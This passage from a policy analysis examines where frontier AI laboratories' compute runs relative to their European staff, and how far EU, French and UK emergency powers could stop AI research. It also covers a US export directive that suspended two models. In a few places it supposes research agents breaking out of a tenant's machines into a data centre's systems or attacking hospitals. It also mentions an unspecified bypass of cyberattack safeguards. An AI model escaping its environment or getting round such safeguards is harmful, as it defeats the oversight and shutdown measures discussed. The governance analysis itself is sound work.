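The same mistake is possible with Anthropic's other European suppliers. Fluidstack was based in London when it agreed to build the sites in Texas and New York. Volta's machines will be in Norway, which is outside the EU and the UK. Forkast reports that Volta's contract is for 133 megawatts, about three times the power of Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

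### What staff in London run their work on

None of these contracts separates the work of London staff from the rest of the company's work. The best guess is that their jobs run in the same places as everyone else's. At a company with a shared pool of chips, software assigns each job to whichever suitable machines are free, and the person who started it may never learn which building it ran in. Distance hardly matters, because a signal takes less than a tenth of a second to cross the Atlantic and back, while an experiment may take hours.

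On that assumption, London staff of the three big laboratories do at least nine-tenths of their computing outside the EU and the UK. The share is probably higher for work on the most capable models, because every extra site that holds their weights must be protected from theft.

DeepMind is the most likely exception, because its London researchers could be running many small experiments at Google's sites in Belgium or the Netherlands. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable sites of their own in the EU or the UK, though they could be using rented chips there.

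Meta's staff in Paris and London probably depend on American machines as well. Meta's Prometheus cluster is in New Albany, Ohio, according to *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, though this is a measuredai newsletter and not a strong source. Meta also has a multi-billion-dollar contract with Nebius, which runs data centres in Finland, France and the UK, but Tech.eu doesn't specify where the machines for that contract are.

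### Recursive and Ineffable

Recursive Superintelligence has the contract most directly concerned with automated AI research. Amazon (2026) announced in July that Recursive would pay $410 million over several years to run its automated research system on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The announcement doesn't name a cloud region. AWS has regions in the United States, in London, and in Dublin, Frankfurt and several other EU cities.

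The size of the deal doesn't show where the machines are either. Anthropic is paying Nscale about $16 million a year per megawatt ($45 billion over six years for 460 megawatts), and Volta about $12.5 million. If Recursive's contract lasts three years at similar prices, it would cover 8 to 11 megawatts. That is between the power use of the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and that of JUPITER in Germany, so an AWS region in Europe could supply it. An American region is more likely, since AWS's largest AI sites are in the United States.

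The location of the machines matters more for Recursive than for most companies because its system is meant to need few people. According to Amazon's announcement, the system beat a two-year-old human record and set new records on three benchmarks, including the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. These are Recursive's own claims, but they are specific, unlike its plans in May. If the system runs in Virginia, the experiments would continue even if the London staff were sent home.

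Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's company in London, has chosen Google as its "preferred cloud partner". It will use one of the largest clusters of Google's A5X machines, which contain Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Google Cloud (2026). This announcement also doesn't give the region where the machines are, though its references to Europe's AI ecosystem and to basing operations in London could easily suggest that they are in London. Because Google is only the "preferred" partner, Ineffable could use other suppliers too.

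Some British start-ups may well be using British machines. Nebius told Tech.eu that it had signed deals with several early-stage AI laboratories in the UK, where it has four data centres, but it wouldn't name them. The article also lists Ineffable and Recursive as examples of new British laboratories, but it doesn't say that they are Nebius customers.

### Who uses Mistral's site

Mistral is the easiest laboratory to trace. It trained Large 4 in its own European data centres, and Data Center Map's *Eclairion Bruyères-le-Châtel* describes Mistral's machines near Paris as an "AI training cluster". Eclairion owns the building and Mistral is the tenant.

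But Mistral shares the site, or soon will. Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral on its $830 million loan, writes that the capacity will "notably" be made available to Nvidia "in relation to the Nvidia Blackwell Architecture", the generation of chips installed there. Gide is French, and "notably" probably translates *notamment*, which usually means "among others". If so, Nvidia is one of several users.

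Gide doesn't say how much of the site Nvidia will get or what it will do there. Nvidia might test software on the chips, rent them to its own customers or use them to train its own AI models. In the last case, people in California would direct AI research on machines in France. The site seems to have room for a second large user, because training Large 4 took about 4,000 chips for two months. Even if the whole run took place at Bruyères-le-Châtel, it used only 29 per cent of the 13,800 chips there. Mistral also needs chips for experiments and for its customers, so an even split with Nvidia seems unlikely, but nothing published rules it out.

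Microsoft may be another foreign user of machines in the EU. Nscale planned to install about 12,600 GB300 chips for Microsoft in Sines, Portugal, from early 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Dell joins Microsoft and Nscale on hyperscale AI capacity*. If the chips are running, they add about 31,500 H100-equivalents to the computing power at known sites in the EU. Their stated purpose is to meet "sovereign AI needs within the EU", which suggests they are more likely to be for European customers than for Microsoft's own researchers.

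### Four groups

The table sorts the laboratories by where their people and machines are. "Here" means inside the EU or the UK. High confidence means a company or its supplier has confirmed the main facts. Medium means several facts support the placement, but neither the company nor its supplier has confirmed it. Low means the placement is based mostly on about 96 per cent of the world's AI compute being abroad.

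| People and machines | Laboratory or team | Confidence | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both here** | Mistral | high | how much of its site others use |
| **People here, machines abroad** | Google DeepMind in London and Paris | medium | experiments at Google's European sites |
| | OpenAI in London and the EU | medium | use of rented chips in Europe |
| | Anthropic in London and the EU | medium | where Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply it from |
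| | Meta in Paris and London | medium | location of the Nebius machines |
| | Microsoft AI in London | medium | use of Microsoft's European regions |
| | Recursive, London staff | low | AWS region |
| | Ineffable | low | Google Cloud region |
| | AMI Labs and the smaller EU developers | low | suppliers and sites |
| **Machines here, people abroad** | Nvidia, at Mistral's site | medium | its share, and whether it does research there |
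| | Microsoft, at Sines | low | whether the site is running, and for whom |
| **Neither here** | Most teams of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, and all or nearly all of xAI | high | occasional use of European chips |

On the working figures, about 200 of the 1,175 researchers, all at Mistral, are in the EU or the UK and use machines that are also there. Nearly all the others, about five in six of the total, probably direct work on machines abroad. A mistake about DeepMind would change this proportion a great deal. A few of the low-confidence placements are likely to be wrong, but they cover so few people that correcting them would hardly change it.

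Google serves customers from Belgium and Finland, but the table leaves this out because it isn't known to include research. It could become important in an emergency, since chips that serve a coding assistant can also run research agents.

### What disclosure would settle

Each laboratory could answer most of these questions with a monthly table showing the hours of chip use in each country, divided into the four uses, and the country of the person or team that started the work. Companies should be able to produce something close to this easily, because they need to record who used which machines in order to manage their costs. For Recursive and Ineffable, the name of the cloud region would be enough. Mistral would need to publish Nvidia's share of its site.

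No EU or UK rule appears to require such a table. The closest is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models on the EU market to document the computing resources, training time and energy used for each model. The authorities can ask to see these documents. The Act doesn't list the machines' location among the required details, though an official could try to argue that it falls under "other relevant details related to the training". The documents aren't public, and they describe finished models rather than a research team's daily experiments.

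Two other EU laws require some disclosure, but even together they would not show where a London researcher's experiment ran. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report each centre's location and energy use every year, but not who its customers are. The Data Act requires cloud companies to publish which jurisdiction the infrastructure for each service falls under, but not which customer uses it.

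The UK has no AI statute comparable to the EU's. A cyber-security bill the government introduced in November 2025 would put large data centres under a regulator, but its purpose is to protect them from attacks and failures, not to record what their customers do.

The most informative disclosures so far are in Anthropic's American stock-market filing. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that even there the company redacted the total of its computing commitments. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found little public data even on which kinds of chip each developer trains on. For now, a European government that wanted to know where the work runs before issuing an order would have to ask the laboratories, which might not answer.

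## Establishing how far an order can bind conduct abroad

A European emergency order can forbid some things that people do in other countries, but officials can enforce it only against people, companies and property within their reach. The effect of a British order against research running in Virginia therefore depends largely on whether somebody in Britain has both the duty and the means to stop it.

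### A collision at sea

The distinction between making rules and enforcing them owes much to a shipping accident. In August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish coal ship, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas and cut it in two, killing eight Turkish people. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a small fine. France objected that Turkey could not try him unless a rule of international law permitted it.

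The Permanent Court of International Justice decided for Turkey in 1927, by the casting vote of the court's president. It held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule or treaty permits it, but that inside its own territory a state has wide discretion to apply its laws and courts to things people did elsewhere. Lawyers now call the first the power to enforce and the second the power to prescribe. Turkey could apply its criminal law to a decision a Frenchman made on a French ship, but it could arrest him only because he had come ashore.

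*Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* argued that no state's law can be binding outside its territory. This is roughly the premise about European emergency law, and the majority rejected it in the 1927 judgment. Later treaties reversed the result for ship collisions, and most international lawyers now think that a state needs a recognised link, such as a person's nationality or harm within its territory, before it applies its law abroad. That is stricter than the 1927 judgment, but it still lets a government make rules for its own citizens and companies wherever they are.

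### Orders to a company about what it holds abroad

Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) tested how far its orders could reach abroad in a case against KBR, an American engineering group. The SFO was investigating KBR's British subsidiary, which handed over some documents and said that its parent in the United States held any others. The SFO then insisted that officers of the parent attend a meeting in London in July 2017. When they said their board needed time to consider, the SFO added the general counsel's name to a notice it had drafted that morning and handed it to her. The notice required the American company to produce the documents, with a criminal penalty for refusing.

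In *R (on the application of KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the SFO had no power under the Criminal Justice Act 1987 to make a foreign company with no UK presence produce documents held abroad. The court started from the presumption that Parliament doesn't intend its laws to apply abroad unless it shows otherwise, and found nothing in the Act's wording or history that did so. The history suggested instead that Parliament expected the SFO to get foreign evidence by asking other governments for help. The parent company, KBR, Inc, had never done business in Britain or had an office there. Lieutenant Demons's trip ashore gave Turkey power over him personally, but the visit to London by KBR's officers, including its general counsel, gave Britain no power over the company.

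Both sides in the case accepted, however, that the SFO could have made a British-registered company produce documents it held abroad. The lower court had thought it "scarcely credible" that such a company could refuse because its files were on a foreign server. The UK Supreme Court expressly left aside foreign companies that have a registered office or fixed place of business in Britain, or that carry on business there. An American laboratory that sells subscriptions directly to British customers might fall into that last group, which would make it easier to reach than KBR's parent was.

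KBR is only a guide to how courts would read an emergency order, because the case concerned one law about documents. Parliament could pass a law that expressly covers research abroad. That doesn't settle whether ministers could extend an order that far under their existing powers, and the presumption would count against them if the wording were vague. Producing documents is also a much smaller demand than stopping work. The company can send copies and leave the documents where they are, whereas halting a data centre in Virginia would affect American employees, customers and possibly the American government.

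### Foreign conduct with effects in Europe

EU competition law reaches further, because it can apply to foreign companies whose conduct affects the European market. In the Wood Pulp case of 1988, the European Commission had accused producers from Finland (not yet a member state), the United States, Canada and elsewhere of coordinating the prices they charged European buyers. The producers replied that they had made any such arrangement outside Europe. The European Court of Justice held that the deciding factor was where they carried it out, and that they had done so in Europe by selling to buyers there.

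In the 2017 Intel case, the Court went further and accepted that EU competition law applies where conduct will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the EU. The Commission had accused Intel of paying computer makers, including Lenovo in China, to avoid or delay machines with chips from its rival AMD. Intel argued that its deals with Lenovo had too little to do with Europe. The Court assessed Intel's strategy as a whole instead of asking whether each deal had a substantial effect by itself.

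A government worried about AI could try to use the same reasoning to argue that a model that improves itself in California could do foreseeable and substantial harm in Europe. It would be harder to show that the effect is "immediate", because an experiment on a training method has no effect in Europe until someone uses the result in a model and that model does something, perhaps a year later. A court might accept the argument if the danger looked close enough, but both judgments interpret competition law, so an emergency measure would need its own legal basis for applying to conduct abroad.

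Enforcement again depends on the company having something in Europe to lose. Intel had a factory in Ireland and a large European business, so it contested the Commission's €1.06 billion fine in court for years and eventually had it annulled for reasons unrelated to territory. A laboratory that had already pulled out of Europe could ignore such a fine.

### Worldwide orders to online services

Two judgments of autumn 2019 dealt with orders to change an online service worldwide. Google v CNIL arose after the French data protection authority fined Google €100,000 for removing certain search results about people only from its European sites. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU law requires removal across the member states, along with measures that at least seriously discourage people in the EU from finding the links another way. The Court also held that EU law neither requires nor prohibits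 worldwide removal, so a national authority could order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

Nine days later, the Court decided Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook, which concerned a post insulting an Austrian politician. It held that the EU's e-commerce rules do not prevent a national court from ordering Facebook to remove such a post worldwide, as long as the order respects international law.

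These cases are the best European precedent for ordering a company to do something that takes effect in every country. Cancelling a batch of agents is technically fairly similar to deleting a post. But the judgments established only that EU law does not prevent worldwide orders. The power to make one has to come from national law, and the defendant in the Facebook case was the company's Irish subsidiary, which is inside the EU. A laboratory that stops its research worldwide may also lose its lead, a much greater loss than Facebook suffers when one post disappears.

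### Reach through the market: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also ask for measures to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the EU. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers binding. A company that doesn't comply with a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

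The Commission could have an American model withdrawn from the European market, but the laboratory could go on using it in California to build the next one. The laboratory might choose to stop, but only for the commercial reason of getting back into that market.

It is disputed whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only for its own work. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the arguments in detail and concludes that the Act covers much of this internal use. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

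The Act's text gives clear grounds for disagreeing with him. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is on the market or in service. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, adds that the duties for models should not apply to a company's own model used in "purely internal processes" if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

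Pistillo's main reply depends on the Act's distinction between a model and a system. Connecting a model to the tools a research agent needs makes it part of an AI system, and the Act covers systems that a developer puts into service "for own use in the Union". Under recital 97, a model counts as being on the market once its developer has built it into its own system and put that system into service. On this reading, a laboratory that lets its Paris staff use an unreleased coding agent has placed the model inside it on the EU market.

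The step from model to system is convincing, since nobody automates research with bare weights. The weak point is that the same recital contains the exception for internal processes. A laboratory would argue that it can serve its customers without the research agent. The Commission could answer that the agent is essential to next year's products. The Commission's guidelines support Pistillo's argument a little, because they list use for "internal processes" among their examples of placing a model on the market, but he still calls the question open.

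Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a developer has built and put into service specifically and solely for "scientific research and development". A laboratory could argue that this covers automated AI research. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, because a model that the laboratory also sells, or uses to write its contracts, has more than one purpose. Recital 25 also separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the model or system goes into service.

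To separate scientific research from product development, he borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH counts research as scientific if it uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, and treats scaling up production as product development. Training a small model to study one kind of failure would be the equivalent of laboratory-scale chemistry, while using thousands of agents to improve the next commercial model would be closer to running a pilot plant. The analogy seems sensible, but a court wouldn't have to adopt it. As he acknowledges, under the EU's data protection law "scientific research" should be read broadly and includes technological development and privately funded research, which would favour the laboratories.

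The table applies these arguments to a general-purpose model whose developer is outside the EU.

| What the laboratory does with the model | Does the Act cover the model? |
|---|---|
| Sells access to it in the EU | yes |
| Doesn't sell it, but staff in Paris use it in a research agent | arguable |
| Runs the agent only in California and sends the results to staff in Paris | arguable for the agent as a system, doubtful for the model |
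| Runs the agent only in California and London and sends nothing to the EU | no |

The California-to-Paris case is uncertain because the Act covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but has no matching rule for models, and Article 93 is about models. London is in the last row because the Act has no force in Britain.

A laboratory could move its unreleased model into the last row by cutting off its EU staff. On the working figures, the four leading American companies together have only about 115 frontier researchers in the EU, so this would be easy to do. If the model stayed in scope, the Commission's best tool would be the measures to reduce risk, which might include limits on a model's internal use. But those require an evaluation first, which the Commission could not finish overnight.

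### Three hard cases

The case of the London researcher whose agents run in Virginia is the easiest of the three. A ban on directing agents from London is purely territorial, wherever the chips are, because she gives her instructions in London. An order to cancel her running agents is territorial for the same reason, but it works only if the company's software lets her cancel them. If her employer had already transferred the agents to a colleague in California and closed her access, a court would be unlikely to punish her for failing to stop them.

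A researcher might also leave for San Francisco. If she is British, a British law can in principle still apply to her there, because international law allows a state to regulate its nationals abroad. The order would have to be clearly worded to apply abroad, and the police would have to wait for her to return before enforcing it. If she is French, Britain cannot rely on nationality to regulate her once she has left.

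The second case is Nscale, the London company that is to supply Anthropic from a site in West Virginia starting at the end of 2027. An order addressed to Nscale could be worded to cover that site, and Nscale's directors could then face a penalty in London for leaving the machines on. Such an order would extend British power beyond the border, following the reasoning in KBR about a British company's documents held abroad.

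A UK order might still not stop the machines. If an American subsidiary owns or operates them, the London directors may be able to instruct it but can't shut the machines down themselves. Anthropic could ask an American court to order the site to keep running, and the staff in West Virginia would be more likely to obey that court than a minister in London. The US government could also forbid the shutdown. The UK Supreme Court warned that a law requiring people to act in a foreign country in breach of that country's own law may violate international law, so British judges might read the order narrowly to avoid the conflict. An estimate should therefore treat these machines as out of reach, with some chance that the company would comply.

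In the third case, a British order stops a project at an American laboratory's London subsidiary, and the parent continues it in California. This is close to the facts of KBR, and the parent would probably win. Even the High Court, which ruled for the SFO, did not think that owning a British company was enough to bring a foreign parent within the statute's reach. Clifford Chance's *The High Court of Justice has confirmed that the SFO can compel some foreign companies* (2018) quotes Lord Justice Gross as saying that such a test would "ensnare sundry parent companies". He instead required a "sufficient connection" between the foreign company and Britain. The UK Supreme Court later rejected that test too, as an illegitimate rewriting of the statute.

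The High Court also held that a parent company's voluntary cooperation did not help to create a sufficient connection. This is useful to a government in an emergency, because an American laboratory could pause its research at Britain's request without giving Britain an argument that it is legally required to do so.

If a parent company refused to comply, its subsidiary would still have an office, equipment and a bank account in London. The government could penalise the subsidiary for breaking the order, but not if it had complied by sending its staff home. A court might accept that an order can bind a parent that does business directly with British customers, since KBR left that open. Even then, the government would struggle to collect a penalty from the parent's property in California, because American courts generally don't enforce other countries' penalties.

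### How the United States withdrew two models worldwide

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to two AI models in one evening, which a European government would find very hard to do. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive covering its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, but its other models stayed available.

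The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. The company disputed that the method was serious. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws.

The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) says that the US Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic could release the models to any foreign person, and that the company couldn't separate foreign from domestic users at short notice. Anthropic therefore shut the models down worldwide, although the US government had not ordered it to switch them off for Americans. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic had asked Amazon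 Web Services to revoke access in all regions, which would include those in Europe.

The shutdown lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity.

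National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The controls had a large effect abroad, but American officials enforced them entirely at home, by sending a letter to an American company that could turn off its own service everywhere. They didn't have to enter a data centre or serve papers in Europe. European governments would have difficulty doing the same because the companies with that control over the leading models are American.

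The directive was also narrower than a halt to research. Under its terms, Anthropic's foreign employees in London or San Francisco could not use the two models in their work, but their American colleagues could, and everyone could still use the older models.

A European government could do the same to a developer based in its own country. France could order Mistral to shut down its online service for customers worldwide, and Mistral would have to obey or face penalties in France. The published copies of Large 4 would stay in use, however.

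## Checking what existing emergency powers could order on site

A government can send police to sites in its own territory, but it needs a law that lets them act. An emergency law's effect depends on what triggers it, whom and what it binds, who carries it out and how long it lasts. A good test is whether the law could reach both a data centre, such as Mistral's near Paris, and a research team in a London or Paris office that has only laptops because its experiments run on machines in America. About five in six frontier researchers in the EU and the UK probably direct work on machines abroad, so a law that can only close data centres would leave most of them able to keep working.

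### An EU regulation under Article 122

Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", particularly when supplies run short. The Council acts on a proposal from the European Commission and needs a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The process is months shorter because the European Parliament has no vote.

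The Council has used the article fairly boldly. In October 2022, during the energy crisis, it required member states to cut electricity use at peak hours by 5 per cent and capped the revenues of some power producers. In December 2025 it banned transfers of the Russian central bank's frozen assets back to Russia. The ban is the better precedent for a halt to research, because it forbade private companies to do something. The Council adopted it nine days after the Commission proposed it, which is very fast for a new EU law but not immediate.

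Meeting the condition for using the article would be a bigger obstacle than acting quickly. If AI agents had knocked out banks or power stations, the Council could easily describe its response as an economic measure. A warning that the next model might be dangerous has much less to do with the economic situation, and the treaties leave national security to the member states. The Parliament has also shown that it will contest broad uses of the article, taking the Council to court in 2025 for basing a €150 billion defence loan scheme on it.

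A Council regulation directly binds people and companies throughout the EU. It could forbid a data centre from running AI experiments and forbid a researcher in Paris from directing them from a laptop. The second ban would restrict scientific research, a freedom that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects, so the Council would have to show that the ban was proportionate. Article 122 itself sets no time limit. The 2022 energy measures had end dates, and the Council extended some of them.

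The EU has no force of its own to close a building. Its closest equivalent is the Commission's competition inspectors, who can enter a company's offices unannounced and seal rooms during an inspection. The Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million in 2008 over a broken seal. But if a company refuses the inspectors entry, they have to ask the national police for help. Enforcing an Article 122 regulation would likewise depend on French officers at Bruyères-le-Châtel and Irish officers in Dublin, and a government that had voted against the regulation might be slow to send them.

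### The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act

The EU also has a crisis law, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2747), which has applied since May 2026. EU lawmakers passed it in response to the first months of the Covid pandemic, when member states closed borders and banned mask exports. If a crisis severely disrupts free movement or essential supply chains, the Council can declare an emergency for up to six months and then extend it.

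During an emergency, the Commission can ask companies for information about their stocks and production, and ask them to prioritise certain orders. A company can decline a priority order if it gives its reasons. The Act also limits the border restrictions that member states may impose and allows joint purchasing, and related laws speed up the approval of scarce products. These measures are meant to keep goods and services moving, and none of them allows anyone to stop a lawful activity. The Act excludes semiconductors, so it doesn't cover the supply of AI chips.

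The Act is therefore no use against either target. It regulates trade, as does the power to withdraw a model from the market under Article 93 of the AI Act, and neither gives officials a reason to enter a building and switch anything off.

### Requisition in France

Closing a site in the EU would thus fall to the country where it is located. For Mistral's machines near Paris, that country is France, which has several overlapping powers.

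The quickest of these powers belongs to the prefect, who represents the central government in each of France's departments. If an emergency threatens public order or safety and the prefect's ordinary means are not enough, the prefect can requisition any property or service, call up the people needed to run it, and order "any useful measure". The order must state its reasons and duration, and it can last until the threat has ended. The prefect can have it carried out by force. Anyone who refuses risks six months in prison and a €10,000 fine.

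At Bruyères-le-Châtel, the prefect of Essonne could sign an order in the evening and have police at the gate that night. Police officers don't know how to stop 13,800 chips without damaging them, so the prefect could use the power to call up staff and require engineers from Mistral or its landlord, Eclairion, to shut the machines down in the right order. Mistral's researchers could still log in from home to its machines elsewhere. Stopping all of Mistral's work would take further orders in each place where it has chips.

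Requisition powers are harder to use against an office without servers, because governments normally use them to make people work rather than to stop them. During the fuel strikes of October 2010, French prefects requisitioned refinery staff to restore fuel supplies. A court in Melun suspended the order for the Grandpuits refinery because it covered nearly the whole workforce, which was more than the emergency required. If Google's team in Paris runs its experiments in Ohio, the state can requisition little more than the team's laptops. To forbid the researchers to work, the authorities would have to rely on the words "any useful measure", and a court might not accept that.

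For a national threat, the government can use the defence code instead. Since a 2023 reform, it can requisition any person, property or service by a decree of the Council of Ministers if there is a present or foreseeable threat to the protection of the population or to activities essential to the life of the nation. Because the threat need only be foreseeable, this power is more suitable than the prefect's for a model that hasn't yet done any harm, and one decree can cover the whole country. The power has the same weakness against the office team.

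In May 2024 the French prime minister blocked TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, during violent unrest. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled in April 2025 that the block was unlawful. The court accepted that a government could cut off a whole service in exceptional circumstances, but only for as long as it needed to find a less drastic measure. The TikTok block had no such limit. An open-ended closure of a shared data centre to stop one tenant would have the same fault.

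None of this applies to machines in other member states. German authorities would need a power under German law to act on JUPITER, and Finnish authorities would need one under Finnish law to act on Nebius's site at Mäntsälä.

### Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act

British ministers have much broader powers under Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. No government has used Part 2, not even during the pandemic, when ministers relied on public health law and a new Act. Courts have therefore never tested its limits.

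Under section 19, the trigger is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. A threat to human welfare counts only if the situation causes, or "may cause", something on a set list. The list includes loss of life, damage to property, and disruption to health services, communications or supplies of money, food, water or energy, but not mass unemployment.

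The cause can lie abroad, but the threatened damage has to be in the UK. Agents in Virginia would meet the test if they attacked British hospitals, but not if they attacked only American ones, however bad the damage.

Section 21 adds three conditions: the emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur; the new rules must be necessary; and the need for them must be urgent. The Act defines an emergency as a situation that *threatens* serious damage, so ministers could argue that one began when a laboratory started to train a model, even if a danger six months away may not seem "about to occur". They would find it harder to show urgency, since six months normally gives Parliament time to pass an ordinary law. Their case for urgency would be much stronger if the training run was due to finish that weekend.

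Once ministers meet the conditions, they can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. Section 22 mentions requisitioning, confiscating or destroying property (with or without compensation), banning travel or assemblies, and prohibiting "other specified activities". The regulations can also change existing Acts and let ministers give spoken orders.

The regulations could authorise officials to enter a data centre, take control of the machines and order the operator's staff to switch them off. To stop the office team, ministers could make it an offence for anyone in the UK to direct AI development or to leave agents running when they could cancel them. The ban would also apply to researchers working from home. No other existing power considered here clearly covers them.

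The most important limit is proportionality. Under section 23, each provision must be appropriate for preventing, controlling or mitigating the emergency, and in proportion to it. Ministers could easily show this if the dangerous agents were running in a data centre in Bristol. If the agents were in Virginia and would keep running whatever the UK government did, the laboratory's lawyers would question whether sending its British staff home mitigated the emergency. Ministers could reply that slowing the work is a form of mitigation. That argument is reasonable if the British team directs an important part of the project, but weak if the team is thirty people whose colleagues can take over. The courts could quash the regulations, because the Act treats them as secondary legislation for human rights purposes even when they amend an Act of Parliament.

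The UK Parliament also kept the penalties low. An offence under the regulations carries at most three months in prison or a "level 5" fine, which is £5,000 in Scotland and generally unlimited in England and Wales. OpenAI's British subsidiary spends more than £5,000 a day on its average employee. Fines matter less at a data centre, because officials can take the machines whether or not anyone obeys. The office team can carry on in secret, so the risk of prison matters more.

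The regulations also expire quickly. If a minister made them on 1 March and laid them before Parliament the next day, they would lapse at the end of 8 March unless both Houses had approved them, and at the end of 30 March in any case. If Parliament was in recess, it would have to meet within five days. Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones lapse, so a halt could last for months, but each new set would have to meet all the conditions again.

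The King normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, on ministers' advice. If that would cause serious delay, the prime minister or another senior minister can make them alone. Ministers should consult the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish authorities if the regulations affect them, but can skip this when time is short. The whole process could legally take an evening, but in practice it would take longer unless officials already had a draft and a list of addresses.

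### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The list of addresses may come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which amends the UK's 2018 cyber-security regulations for essential services such as energy, transport and health. Clause 13 would require data centre operators to give regulators their names, addresses and other details, as the minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, explained (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 13*, 2026).

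The Bill would cover data centres whose computing equipment has a rated power of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own needs, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them. Isambard-AI, which uses about 5 megawatts, would probably be covered because the University of Bristol shares it with other researchers. A cluster of the same size that a private laboratory ran only for its own needs would not be covered.

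An office without machines is not a data centre, whatever the threshold. A laboratory could still come under the Bill in another way. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) records that the Bill also covers managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT, and lets regulators designate critical suppliers. The laboratory would then have duties because of the services it sells. The Bill regulates the security of computer systems and doesn't cover research as such.

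Clause 43 gives ministers the power closest to an emergency order. They could direct a regulated organisation to do or stop doing something if its network and information systems created a risk to national security. If agents had broken out of a tenant's machines and into the data centre's own systems, a direction to disconnect that tenant would probably be lawful. If the tenant was instead training a dangerous model while every system in the building worked as intended, ministers would struggle to say that the operator's systems were the source of the risk.

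These directions could be partly secret. The Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked in committee whether Parliament would have some way to scrutinise even redacted directions. Narayan said yes, but Spencer raised the answer again two weeks later after receiving a letter, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

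Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the government proposed 64 amendments of its own in the House of Lords. One group would create "vendor-related directions", aimed at risky suppliers. Under the September wording in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), ministers could forbid a regulated organisation to use another company's goods, services or facilities, or require it to remove or disable them. They could also require it to act outside the UK. A further amendment would let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a minister in the Cabinet Office, use the same powers.

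A minister could use such a direction to make a British hospital stop using an American model. It would be less useful for stopping research, because it deals with what an organisation buys, and a laboratory that rents space in a data centre is the operator's customer, not its supplier. To stop the laboratory from using the building, ministers would first have to bring the laboratory itself under the scheme. That would require both Houses to approve regulations, although the government also proposed a faster procedure for urgent cases.

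### Alex Sobel's last-resort powers

Two politicians tried to add an explicit power to shut AI down. The first was Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, who proposed a new clause in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026). It would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that those data centres use or deploy.

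Eleven other MPs sponsored the clause: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. They included John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and the former Conservative science minister George Freeman. The campaign group ControlAI worked on the clause with Sobel. The government had not endorsed it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

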